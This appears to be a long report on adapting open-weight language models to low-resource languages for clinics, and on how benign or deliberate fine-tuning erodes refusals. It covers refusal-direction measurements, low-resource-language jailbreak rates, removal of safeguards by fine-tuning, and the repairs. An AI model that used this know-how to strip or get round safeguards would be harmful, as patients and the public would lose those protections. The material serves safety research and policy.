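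Schlaepfer also wants developers to document which languages their models cover, and pre-release tests to include safety checks in specific languages. Both measures would help communities that have no bargaining power. If a company had to publish a poor safety result for Chichewa, a health ministry could avoid that model even if the ministry had no influence over how the next one was developed.

### When a hosted model disappears

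On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1. For those 19 days, any service that relied on one of them had to switch to another model or do without. Because the government forced the withdrawal, a good contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the interruption.

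Later that month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview at the US government's request, as Emarat Al Youm's *"أوبن إيه آى" تحد من إصدار نموذج جديد* (2026) reported. For most customers this meant a delay, much less disruptive than losing a model already in use. But a partner that had planned a national launch around the new models would have had to postpone the launch.

OpenAI runs the model for the Abu Dhabi government in data centres inside the UAE, which can keep sensitive data in the country. But OpenAI still provides the service and remains subject to American law. If the US government ordered it to stop, local servers would probably not be enough to keep the model running.

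The Tartu study also considers more ordinary ways to lose a service, such as a technical failure or a price increase that the state cannot afford. According to the study, a home-built replacement could be less capable and less secure than a foreign cloud service. A second supplier helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but Estonia's two suppliers are both American, so the US government could restrict both.

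A partner can keep copies of everything it contributes in case the developer withdraws the model. Estonia's 19 criteria, language tests and curriculum would help it set up a different model, but OpenAI would keep the changes it has made to ChatGPT's weights. A clinic could keep a smaller open-weight model on its own computer, test it on the same patient questions as the hosted one, and limit it to the tasks it handled safely. The smaller model's answers might be worse, but nobody could withdraw it. The clinic would need enough nurses to take calls about the questions it could not answer.

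## How local fine-tuning weakens safety training

A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computer takes over responsibility for the model's safety. The model comes with the developer's safety training, but most of that training is in English, so the model may refuse a harmful request in English and carry out the same request in Chichewa, even before anyone retrains it. Fine-tuning it on harmless local examples can then unintentionally change which requests it refuses.

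### What carries over from English

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that safety training in English transfers unreliably to other languages. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 carried out up to 79 percent of harmful requests in low-resource languages but fewer than 15 percent in high-resource ones. Users who mean no harm can also be harmed. Another study in the review found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, used in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people.

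In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four open models. At each layer of its network, a model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They treated the difference as the model's "refusal direction" in English. They then did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

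*share retained = (t · e) / (e · e)*

Here *e* is the English direction and *t* is the direction in the other language. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If *e* were (4, 0) and *t* were (1, 3), the share would be 4/16, or 25 percent. A model with these values would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the other language, but mostly in a way that its English safety training had not connected to refusal.

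For Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, the share was below 9 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27 percent. On average, the four models had about a 1 percent chance of giving a standard refusal to a harmful request in these languages.

That figure excludes refusals phrased in unusual words or written in the wrong language, and the models often produced garbled text, especially in Amharic. But the models' failure to understand requests cannot explain every case, since Mistral, for example, gave a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so Oppong and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

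Some larger models behave much better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on harmful and harmless requests about local situations, in ten African languages and in English. The researchers wrote the requests with a language model's help, and native speakers checked them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
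|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (hosted) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (hosted) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5, 4 billion | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The judge may favour GPT-5.6 Luna because the same company made both. Even so, the safety gap between English and African languages is small in both hosted models and wide in the open models that a clinic could run. AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen retrained on African languages, is safer than the original in those languages but less safe in English. Local training can therefore improve safety for the people it is meant to serve, perhaps only because the model gets better at their languages.

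A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand a harmful request. Azime and colleagues found that many replies in African languages were harmless only because they were incomplete or incoherent. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had native speakers judge the replies of six older models to 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates were as high as 69 percent in English and as low as zero in Yoruba, but the models often gave no harmful answer in Yoruba because they had not understood the request. Aya 101, a model built for 101 languages, understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests.

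Fine-tuning that improves a model's Yoruba may also lead it to give usable answers to harmful requests that it used to misread. The model's harmful-compliance rate would then rise even if the fine-tuning did not change its refusals.

### An experiment in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data in different languages affects refusals. They had Google's Gemini write 1,000 questions and answers in English and checked by hand that none involved harmful topics. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

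The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each model in each of the nine languages, they did three training runs with a single pass through the examples and three more with three passes. This produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 models. The six originals and 27 models trained with a gentler setting brought the total to 357.

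The models then received 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language they were fine-tuned on. Native speakers had checked the translated requests and rewritten poor translations. Software translated the replies back into English, and another model classified each reply as complying or not. The results below are for a single pass.

After training in Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 carried out four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in English hardly changed how often it complied. In English tests, the model generally carried out fewer harmful requests after training in the other languages, so a team that tested only in English could have concluded that local training had made it safer.

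Unlike the other models, the smallest, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, carried out fewer harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese. The table gives harmful-compliance rates for three of the models, each tested in the language it was trained in.

| Model | Language | Before training | Gentler setting | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
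| | Portuguese | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| | Portuguese | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| | Portuguese | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

The two settings differ in the fixed number by which the software multiplies LoRA's correction before adding it to the weights. Hawkins and colleagues used 8 in the main experiment and 2 in the gentler one. Using the lower number did not always help. It reduced the damage to Gemma in English and Portuguese but not in Hindi, and made no difference to Llama in Portuguese.

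Effects also spread across languages. At the main setting, training in Hindi raised Gemma's compliance with English requests from 30.2 to 76.8 percent, more than training in English did.

In two thirds of cases, training and testing a model in another language raised its compliance by a larger factor than training and testing it in English. Part of this difference arises because compliance usually starts lower in other languages, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger multiple. A rise from 5 to 20 percent is fourfold, but it still leaves a model safer than one that goes from 30 to 45 percent. Compliance may start lower because the models understand the language poorly, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the rise could come from the models getting better at it.

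Changes in general ability do not explain the results well. As they became more compliant, the small Gemma tended to score higher on a short knowledge test, while the small Llama scored lower. In the other Gemma model and both Qwen models, compliance generally fell while knowledge improved or stayed the same. A clinic therefore learns almost nothing about a retrained model's refusals by finding that the model is as knowledgeable as before.

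In the 1-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma models, compliance increased more when the researchers tested in languages with more text online. The larger models showed no clear pattern. The results for Irish, which had the least text online of the languages in the experiment, are hard to interpret because reviewers found that 17 percent of a sample of its translated training examples were wrong, compared with at most 2 percent for any other language.

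To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers calculated the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, much as Oppong and colleagues did, and measured how far fine-tuning moved it. Training in English moved this difference farthest in five of the six models, yet the model's compliance often stayed close to the original rate. Training in other languages often moved it less but changed behaviour more.

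Both Llama models complied more with these small movements, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models refused more. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent relationship. These correlations do not prove that the movements caused the changes in behaviour, but they suggest that a team cannot judge a model's safety by how little fine-tuning has altered it.

### Why harmless examples can do this

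Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to researchers' attention in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The problem also affects hosted models that customers can fine-tune. In a policy brief on that work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) warned that allowing such fine-tuning brings a hosted model's risks closer to those of an open one.

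Ordinary fine-tuning examples show a model answering questions and never show it refusing. Training on them can strengthen the tendency to answer until it outweighs the tendency to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found evidence of this inside a model. They compared the scores it gave to words that typically begin a refusal with the scores for words that begin a compliant answer:

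*margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score*

Suppose a model scores refusal at 12 and compliance at 9 for a harmful request. The margin is 3, so the model will probably refuse. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal score to 11 and raises the compliance score to 13, the margin becomes −2 and the model will probably comply, even though most of the refusal signal remains.

After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the model that Guo and colleagues examined no longer had a positive margin of refusal over compliance. The refusal signal still strengthened from layer to layer, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and became even stronger. When the researchers copied hidden states between the original and fine-tuned versions of the model, the final layer most influenced whether it refused or complied. Across their experiments, some models that had carried out almost no harmful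 requests now carried out as many as 85.7 percent. Accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10 percent.

The difference may lie in how sensitive the two abilities are to small changes in the weights. In the last layer, fine-tuning raised the researchers' measure of sensitivity 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science answers. That explanation also fits their finding that a few safety examples can restore refusals, since fine-tuning has not erased the model's information about what is harmful.

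*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several other proposed explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small share of the model's weights. Fine-tuning may pull a model back towards its behaviour after pretraining, which used far more text than safety training did. Some harmless examples may also resemble harmful ones in ways that affect training.

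Guo and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on which examples are used for fine-tuning. They compared examples that pushed the weights strongly against the safety training, examples that did so very little, and examples chosen at random. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree, so removing the few examples that pushed hardest against the safety training would probably not have prevented the damage.

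*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation of how fine-tuning on material unrelated to safety can weaken a model's refusals. Training on mathematics, for example, may at first change the weights in directions that don't affect refusals. But each step changes the direction of the next, so later steps can gradually alter the weights that refusals depend on. If this is right, a team that checks only the first steps of training will miss the later weakening.

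More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model. They explain why refusals are fragile better than they predict what will happen in a particular language. None of them explains why Portuguese examples made Gemma more compliant in Portuguese, while examples in most languages made the smallest Qwen less compliant.

### A case from telecoms

Fine-tuning on professional material can weaken a model's refusals even without a change of language. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models in English on questions about mobile networks, then tested them on general harmful requests and on 125 written by telecoms experts, such as how to destroy a public base station. A guard model judged the replies. The figures below are for their largest training set, of about 600,000 questions.

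| Model | Correct telecoms answers | Harmful replies to telecoms requests | Harmful replies to general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 29.0% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 28.0% | 5.0% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.7% → 47.6% | 5.5% → 22.0% | 11.3% → 27.0% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 34.7% → 48.8% | 7.0% → 26.0% | 18.2% → 34.5% |

Judging only by the first column of results, all three looked successful. But fine-tuning with even a small set of 80 questions, some of them held back for testing, raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies to telecoms requests from 2.3 to 14.0 percent.

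The researchers also tested two public telecoms models that another team had made by continued pretraining and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. On the general requests, about 78 percent of both models' replies were harmful, compared with 12 percent for Llama and 7 percent for Gemma as fine-tuned by their own developers. The team that made the telecoms models appears to have started from versions that had only been through pretraining, and the conversations it added contained no explicit safety examples, so continued pretraining did not necessarily destroy any safety training.

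A language project can also start from a model that never had safety training. BYOL's Chichewa expert began without Google's fine-tuning, although the later merging may restore some of the missing refusals. A group that downloads a model for continued pretraining should check whether that model has had safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues suspect that the format of telecoms documents contributes to the problem. Earlier research found that training on lists, tables and formulas can change a model's weights in much the same direction as training on harmful examples. Clinical guidelines are full of lists and dosage tables, so a health project might face the same risk. However, the telecoms experiment did not test the same material rewritten as plain prose, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the format.

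### Doubts about the measurements

Most of these studies use a model to judge replies because people rarely have time to read thousands of them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that this can produce badly misleading results. They fine-tuned four models on five kinds of harmless English material and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests.

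Before fine-tuning, the guard model classified 27 percent of Qwen3 4B's replies as harmful. Fine-tuning on school mathematics reduced this to 8.5 percent, while fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions raised it to 48.7 percent. But after the science training, the model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice questions, and the guard model classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Automated scores can therefore make a broken model look dangerous, or make it look safe if the test counts every useless reply as a refusal.

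The measured effect also depends on the test. After mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training examples and less common after that.

Hawkins and colleagues' results have further weaknesses. Their judge read replies that software had translated into English, and in a sample of these translations, only 74 percent kept the original meaning for Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91 percent for the other languages. The researchers argue that even a rough translation usually shows whether a model has complied. They also deliberately used strong training settings, and small models may be easier to disturb than large ones.

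A smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the gentler setting, gave similar results. Llama became more compliant in English tests, and the Qwen models became less compliant. None of the nine languages is African. For a project in Chichewa, the experiment is good evidence that refusals may change, but it can't be used to predict by how much or in which direction.

A fall in compliance with harmful requests can also be a bad sign. The smallest Qwen model also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was breaking down rather than becoming safer. A health assistant that refuses too often could turn away a woman who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, because her question resembles one about self-harm.

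Suppose a clinic's assistant receives 2,000 questions, 20 of which are harmful requests. A model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones would carry out 1 harmful request and wrongly refuse 792 harmless ones. A model that refuses 85 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones would carry out 3 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 99 harmless ones. The first model would have the better safety score, but most clinics would probably choose the second, unless the extra harmful answers could lead to deaths.

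### Accidents and deliberate removal

People can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards on purpose, as *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed. Whoever does this knows the safeguards are gone, and the people most at risk are usually outsiders, such as fraud victims, who may never have used the model.

When a local project accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, it mostly endangers its own users, and neither they nor the project's staff may know. A woman who asks a clinic's assistant in Hausa whether a local product is safe during pregnancy has no reason to suspect that it answers less carefully than it did before fine-tuning. A criminal could also misuse the assistant, but would gain little if other models without safeguards were already available.

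Common safety tests measure the risk to outsiders better than the risk to patients. They use questions such as how to build a bomb or plan a murder, which a maternity clinic will hardly ever receive. A model could give sound advice on pregnancy despite failing many of them, or refuse them all and still tell a patient with a severe headache to rest at home. A change in score after fine-tuning shows that the training has affected the model's refusals, but the clinic has to test the model with its patients' own questions, in their own language, to find out whether those patients are in danger.

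## Keeping safeguards in place after modification

If tests with patients' questions show that fine-tuning has made a clinic's model less careful, the clinic could return to the original model, but it would lose the improvement in Chichewa. Several repairs aim to restore the model's caution while keeping that improvement, though none works reliably. The company that trained the original model can also make some safeguards harder to lose, and lawmakers can decide who has to check them.

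### Adding safety examples

The obvious fix is to add examples of refusals and careful answers to the fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the training set, made early Llama models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that only looked dangerous. A clinic might add a question in Chichewa about ending a pregnancy with a household chemical, paired with an answer that warns of the danger and sends the woman to a nurse.

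The method is less dependable outside English. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, tested several remedies on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, most of which were less safe in Italian than in English. Training on English safety examples sometimes brought no improvement in Italian and made some models worse. Training on examples in both languages repeatedly helped less than the other remedies. Instructions in the prompt generally helped, so a clinic should probably try those first. The training method is unlikely to be dependable in Chichewa, which has far less text available than Italian.

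A project with few safety examples might ask a stronger model to write them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* and found that it reduced the models' safety. They sent about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, then used LoRA to train three open models on its replies. The table shows the models' harmful-compliance rates on a separate set of 3,150 requests.

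| Model | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

Llama's rise in the second column could be chance, but the other two models got worse in repeated runs. About a third of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" cases, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at some length. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally. The reduced set was little more than half as large, so less training may explain part of the improvement. With either set, the models lost 4 to 9 points on a school mathematics test.

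This is awkward for a health project, because patients often need boundary replies. A one-line refusal could harm a woman who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. But the experiment trained the models only on replies to harmful requests. A clinic would mix a few hundred such replies into thousands of ordinary conversations, which may do less damage. Its nurses could write careful answers on the subjects patients raise, and short refusals for requests that no patient has a good reason to make.

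Researchers are also trying to limit which parts of the model the safety examples change. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) pairs safety examples in a well-resourced language with their translations, then concentrates the training on the parts of the network that carry refusals in both languages. On average, fewer attacks succeeded against the resulting models than against models trained with the other methods tested.

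### Merging and patching

BYOL's merging step, which blends the Chichewa expert with Google's own fine-tuned Gemma, recovers some safety without more training. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements about minorities, Google's 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa expert 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. Merging also recovered about half of what the expert had lost on a test of social bias.

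These tests are in English, however, and they measure bias and toxic language, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. Zamir and colleagues warn that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. They call for safety data that communities write themselves and guard models built for one language or a small family of languages.

A group that downloads a fine-tuned model may not know how its makers trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) offers a small patch for such cases. Han and Takahashi calculate a refusal direction from how the original model handles harmful and harmless requests, much as Oppong and colleagues did, and the patch strengthens that direction in the fine-tuned model. If a layer's output were (3, 4) and the refusal direction were (1, 0), their setting of 0.2 for small models would change the output to (3.6, 4). Calculating the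 direction takes a minute or two on one chip, and the same patch fits every model fine-tuned from the same original.

They tested it on eight public models derived from the smallest Llama 3.2 model, alongside two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Version | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
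| Original Llama | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight derived models, average | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With the new patch | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

The new patch raised the average safety score above the original's but led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. This side effect was greater in a group of larger models, with 27 billion parameters, where safety rose by 5.6 points and the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6. Three of the eight small models got worse overall, including Vikhr, a version of Llama retrained for Russian. Vikhr's overall result improved when Han and Takahashi recalculated the direction using ordinary instructions as the harmless requests, so the patch's effect depends heavily on the choice of examples.

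The scores are rough. Three models judged every reply, but all three agreed on only 22 percent of them, and using just one judge could make a measured gain in safety appear as a loss. The tests were also in English. Oppong and colleagues found that the English refusal direction barely reappears in Hausa, Twi or Amharic, so a patch calculated from English requests might do little for a clinic's patients.

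### Retesting in the languages people use

Each repair changes the model again and needs its own test. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports a repair that edits a small share of a model's weights. The researchers tested it on the smallest Llama 3.2 model with 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. Unsafe replies fell from 104 to 38 in Indonesian and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. A developer who looked only at the average, a drop of 34 per language, would have missed the rise in Hebrew.

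A clinic in Malawi should therefore test in Chichewa, in English and in the mix of the two that patients type. It should test in English even if few patients use it, because Hawkins and colleagues found that training in one language can change refusals in another. The test should include harmful requests, harmless ones that look harmful, and real questions from patients. With 200 harmful requests and a true compliance rate of 10 percent, chance can move the result by about 4 points either way, so a rise from 10 to 13 percent would be weak evidence of a real change.

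Few languages have a ready-made safety test. *Mind the Language Gap* (2026) describes a way to build one by automatically generating test requests from categorised pages of the Italian Wikipedia. The resulting test showed consistent differences in what four models refused. A language with a small Wikipedia would need another source of local topics, such as a clinic's treatment guidelines or its hotline records with the names removed. A speaker of the language would still have to check the requests, because a model that is weak in a language such as Chichewa will write poor test requests in it.

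### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The original developer can keep dangerous material out of a model from the start, which no local project can do. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that could help someone develop biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

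Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses to explain something still contains the explanation, and a slight change to its weights can make it answer. Guo and colleagues caused such a change with only 100 harmless examples. If the explanation was never in the training text, somebody has to find the material and teach it to the model at length. Training a model on a clinic's conversations about pregnancy could accidentally weaken its refusals, but could not teach it to engineer a virus.

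Filtering has limits that matter for local projects. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so connecting one to a search engine could supply what its training had left out. A model also needs no special knowledge to do many kinds of harm, such as writing a fraudulent message or telling a patient with a severe headache to rest at home. And some dangerous knowledge is useful, since a health assistant has to know which doses are toxic to warn people about them.

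Filtering works worst when the dangerous ability develops from ordinary skills. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

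Moonshot then tested how often the model could take control of programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the public version solved 81 percent. The failure rate doubled, but the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so about five sixths of the improvement remained after the cuts.

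The timing may be one reason, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The other likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one. A model can lose most of its knowledge of virology and still write good Chichewa, but a developer could not remove the skill of finding flaws without making the model a worse programmer.

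### What European law asks of a modifier

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guidelines describe this threshold as indicative, and they do not bind the courts.

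A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a company trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, and a university then trains all the model's weights on 1 billion tokens of Chichewa and English.

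*original: 6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion = 9.6 × 10²²*

*modification: 6 × 4 billion × 1 billion = 2.4 × 10¹⁹*

The modification uses 0.025 percent of the original computing. To cross the threshold, the university would need more than 1.3 trillion tokens, almost 6,000 times as much Chichewa as Yu and colleagues could find. Even their run on 25 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages, would use 0.6 percent of the original computing.

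Many modifiers will not know how much computing was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The university's modification would use far less than either figure. The original model in this example was trained with just under 10²³ operations, the level above which the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose.

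The amount of computing used to modify a model is a sensible measure of whether somebody has in effect made a new one, but a poor guide to whether they have weakened its safeguards. The 100 examples that removed a model's preference for refusing took almost no computing. Crossing the threshold would also not oblige the new provider to evaluate the model for dangerous behaviour, which is the duty patients need most, unless the model poses systemic risk. For an ordinary model, the Act requires the new provider to document the modification, summarise the data it added and have a policy on copyright.

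Its separate rules for high-risk systems come closer, because they depend on what a system is for. Somebody who gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, becomes its provider. Once those rules apply, the provider will have to manage risks, test the system and make human oversight possible. A chatbot that answers routine questions about pregnancy might not count as high-risk, and a service that operates only in Malawi is outside the Act. Malawi's health ministry could get much of the same protection by writing contracts that require a supplier to repeat an agreed Chichewa test after every change to the model and publish the results.

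### Licences and their enforcement

A developer that publishes weights can set its own conditions. Google's terms for Gemma 3, the model behind BYOL, require anyone who passes on a modified version to mark the changed files and to bind the next user to Google's list of prohibited uses. OpenAI instead released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. Kimi K3 came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

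Licences of this kind govern what people do with a model. They could also require a project to retest a modified model before sharing it and publish how often it complies with harmful requests. A clinic choosing a base model would find that figure more useful than another list of forbidden uses. The requirement would need to be easy to meet, or volunteers would not share their models.

Licence terms are hard to enforce because a developer usually learns of a breach only if someone reports it. The developer can then sue or ask a website to take down the modified model, but neither step removes the copies people have already downloaded. Licences can still improve the habits of honest projects, and a charity with a reputation to protect will probably comply even without enforcement. They offer little protection against fraudsters and others who mean harm, because those people will ignore the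 terms.

### How much danger a local version adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm people can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Suppose a university publishes a Chichewa version of a public model and later finds that it refuses only half as many harmful requests as the original. The university has added very little marginal risk, because a criminal could already download the original, or another public model with weaker safeguards, and use it in English.

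The argument is weaker for the one ability the university has improved, which is writing Chichewa. A model that writes natural Chichewa can also write convincing fraudulent messages in it, which the original could not, and the victims would be the people the project meant to help. Some hosted models already write African languages well, but their developers can block a customer who uses them for fraud. A project that publishes its weights should at least test for fraud and harassment in its own language, because general tests for weapons and hacking will miss them.

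The choice is much harder for the company that first publishes a highly capable model. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It also says that K3.1 Pro is no better at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, more than K3.1 Pro. Another argument for open access is fairness. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes China's president, Xi Jinping, calling for the prevention of "new historical injustice in AI". China's companies gain from that message, but a ministry that lost access to a hosted model in June 2026 would have reason to agree with it.

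The argument for withholding model weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published. A closed model equally good at hacking is therefore a poor comparison, because its developer can still watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American governments tested it. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The British AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and warns that the risk of misuse is irreversible.

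Comparing each release with what is already public can also hide a large change. If Moonshot justifies its release by pointing to DeepSeek's model, and the next developer points to Moonshot's, every step looks small while the danger keeps growing. Moonshot's own score went from 33 to 81 percent in a single release. A developer should ask both whether somebody else has published something similar and whether defenders are ready for the ability it is about to make permanently available.

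Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Once a model is public, strict rules for everyone who adapts it would burden universities and clinics but hardly slow a criminal. A local project is mainly responsible to the people who will rely on its answers. Most of the danger to outsiders depends on the earlier decision to publish the model, so demanding tests would do the most good before that decision.

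Such tests would have little effect on local projects at first. A clinic cannot run a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and BYOL's largest model has 12 billion. But projects such as Kakugo also use large open models to generate training data for small ones, and a national computing centre could run a large model for a ministry that does not want to depend on a foreign company. If developers stopped publishing their strongest models, these projects would have to use older ones or rely on hosted services that a company or government can withdraw.
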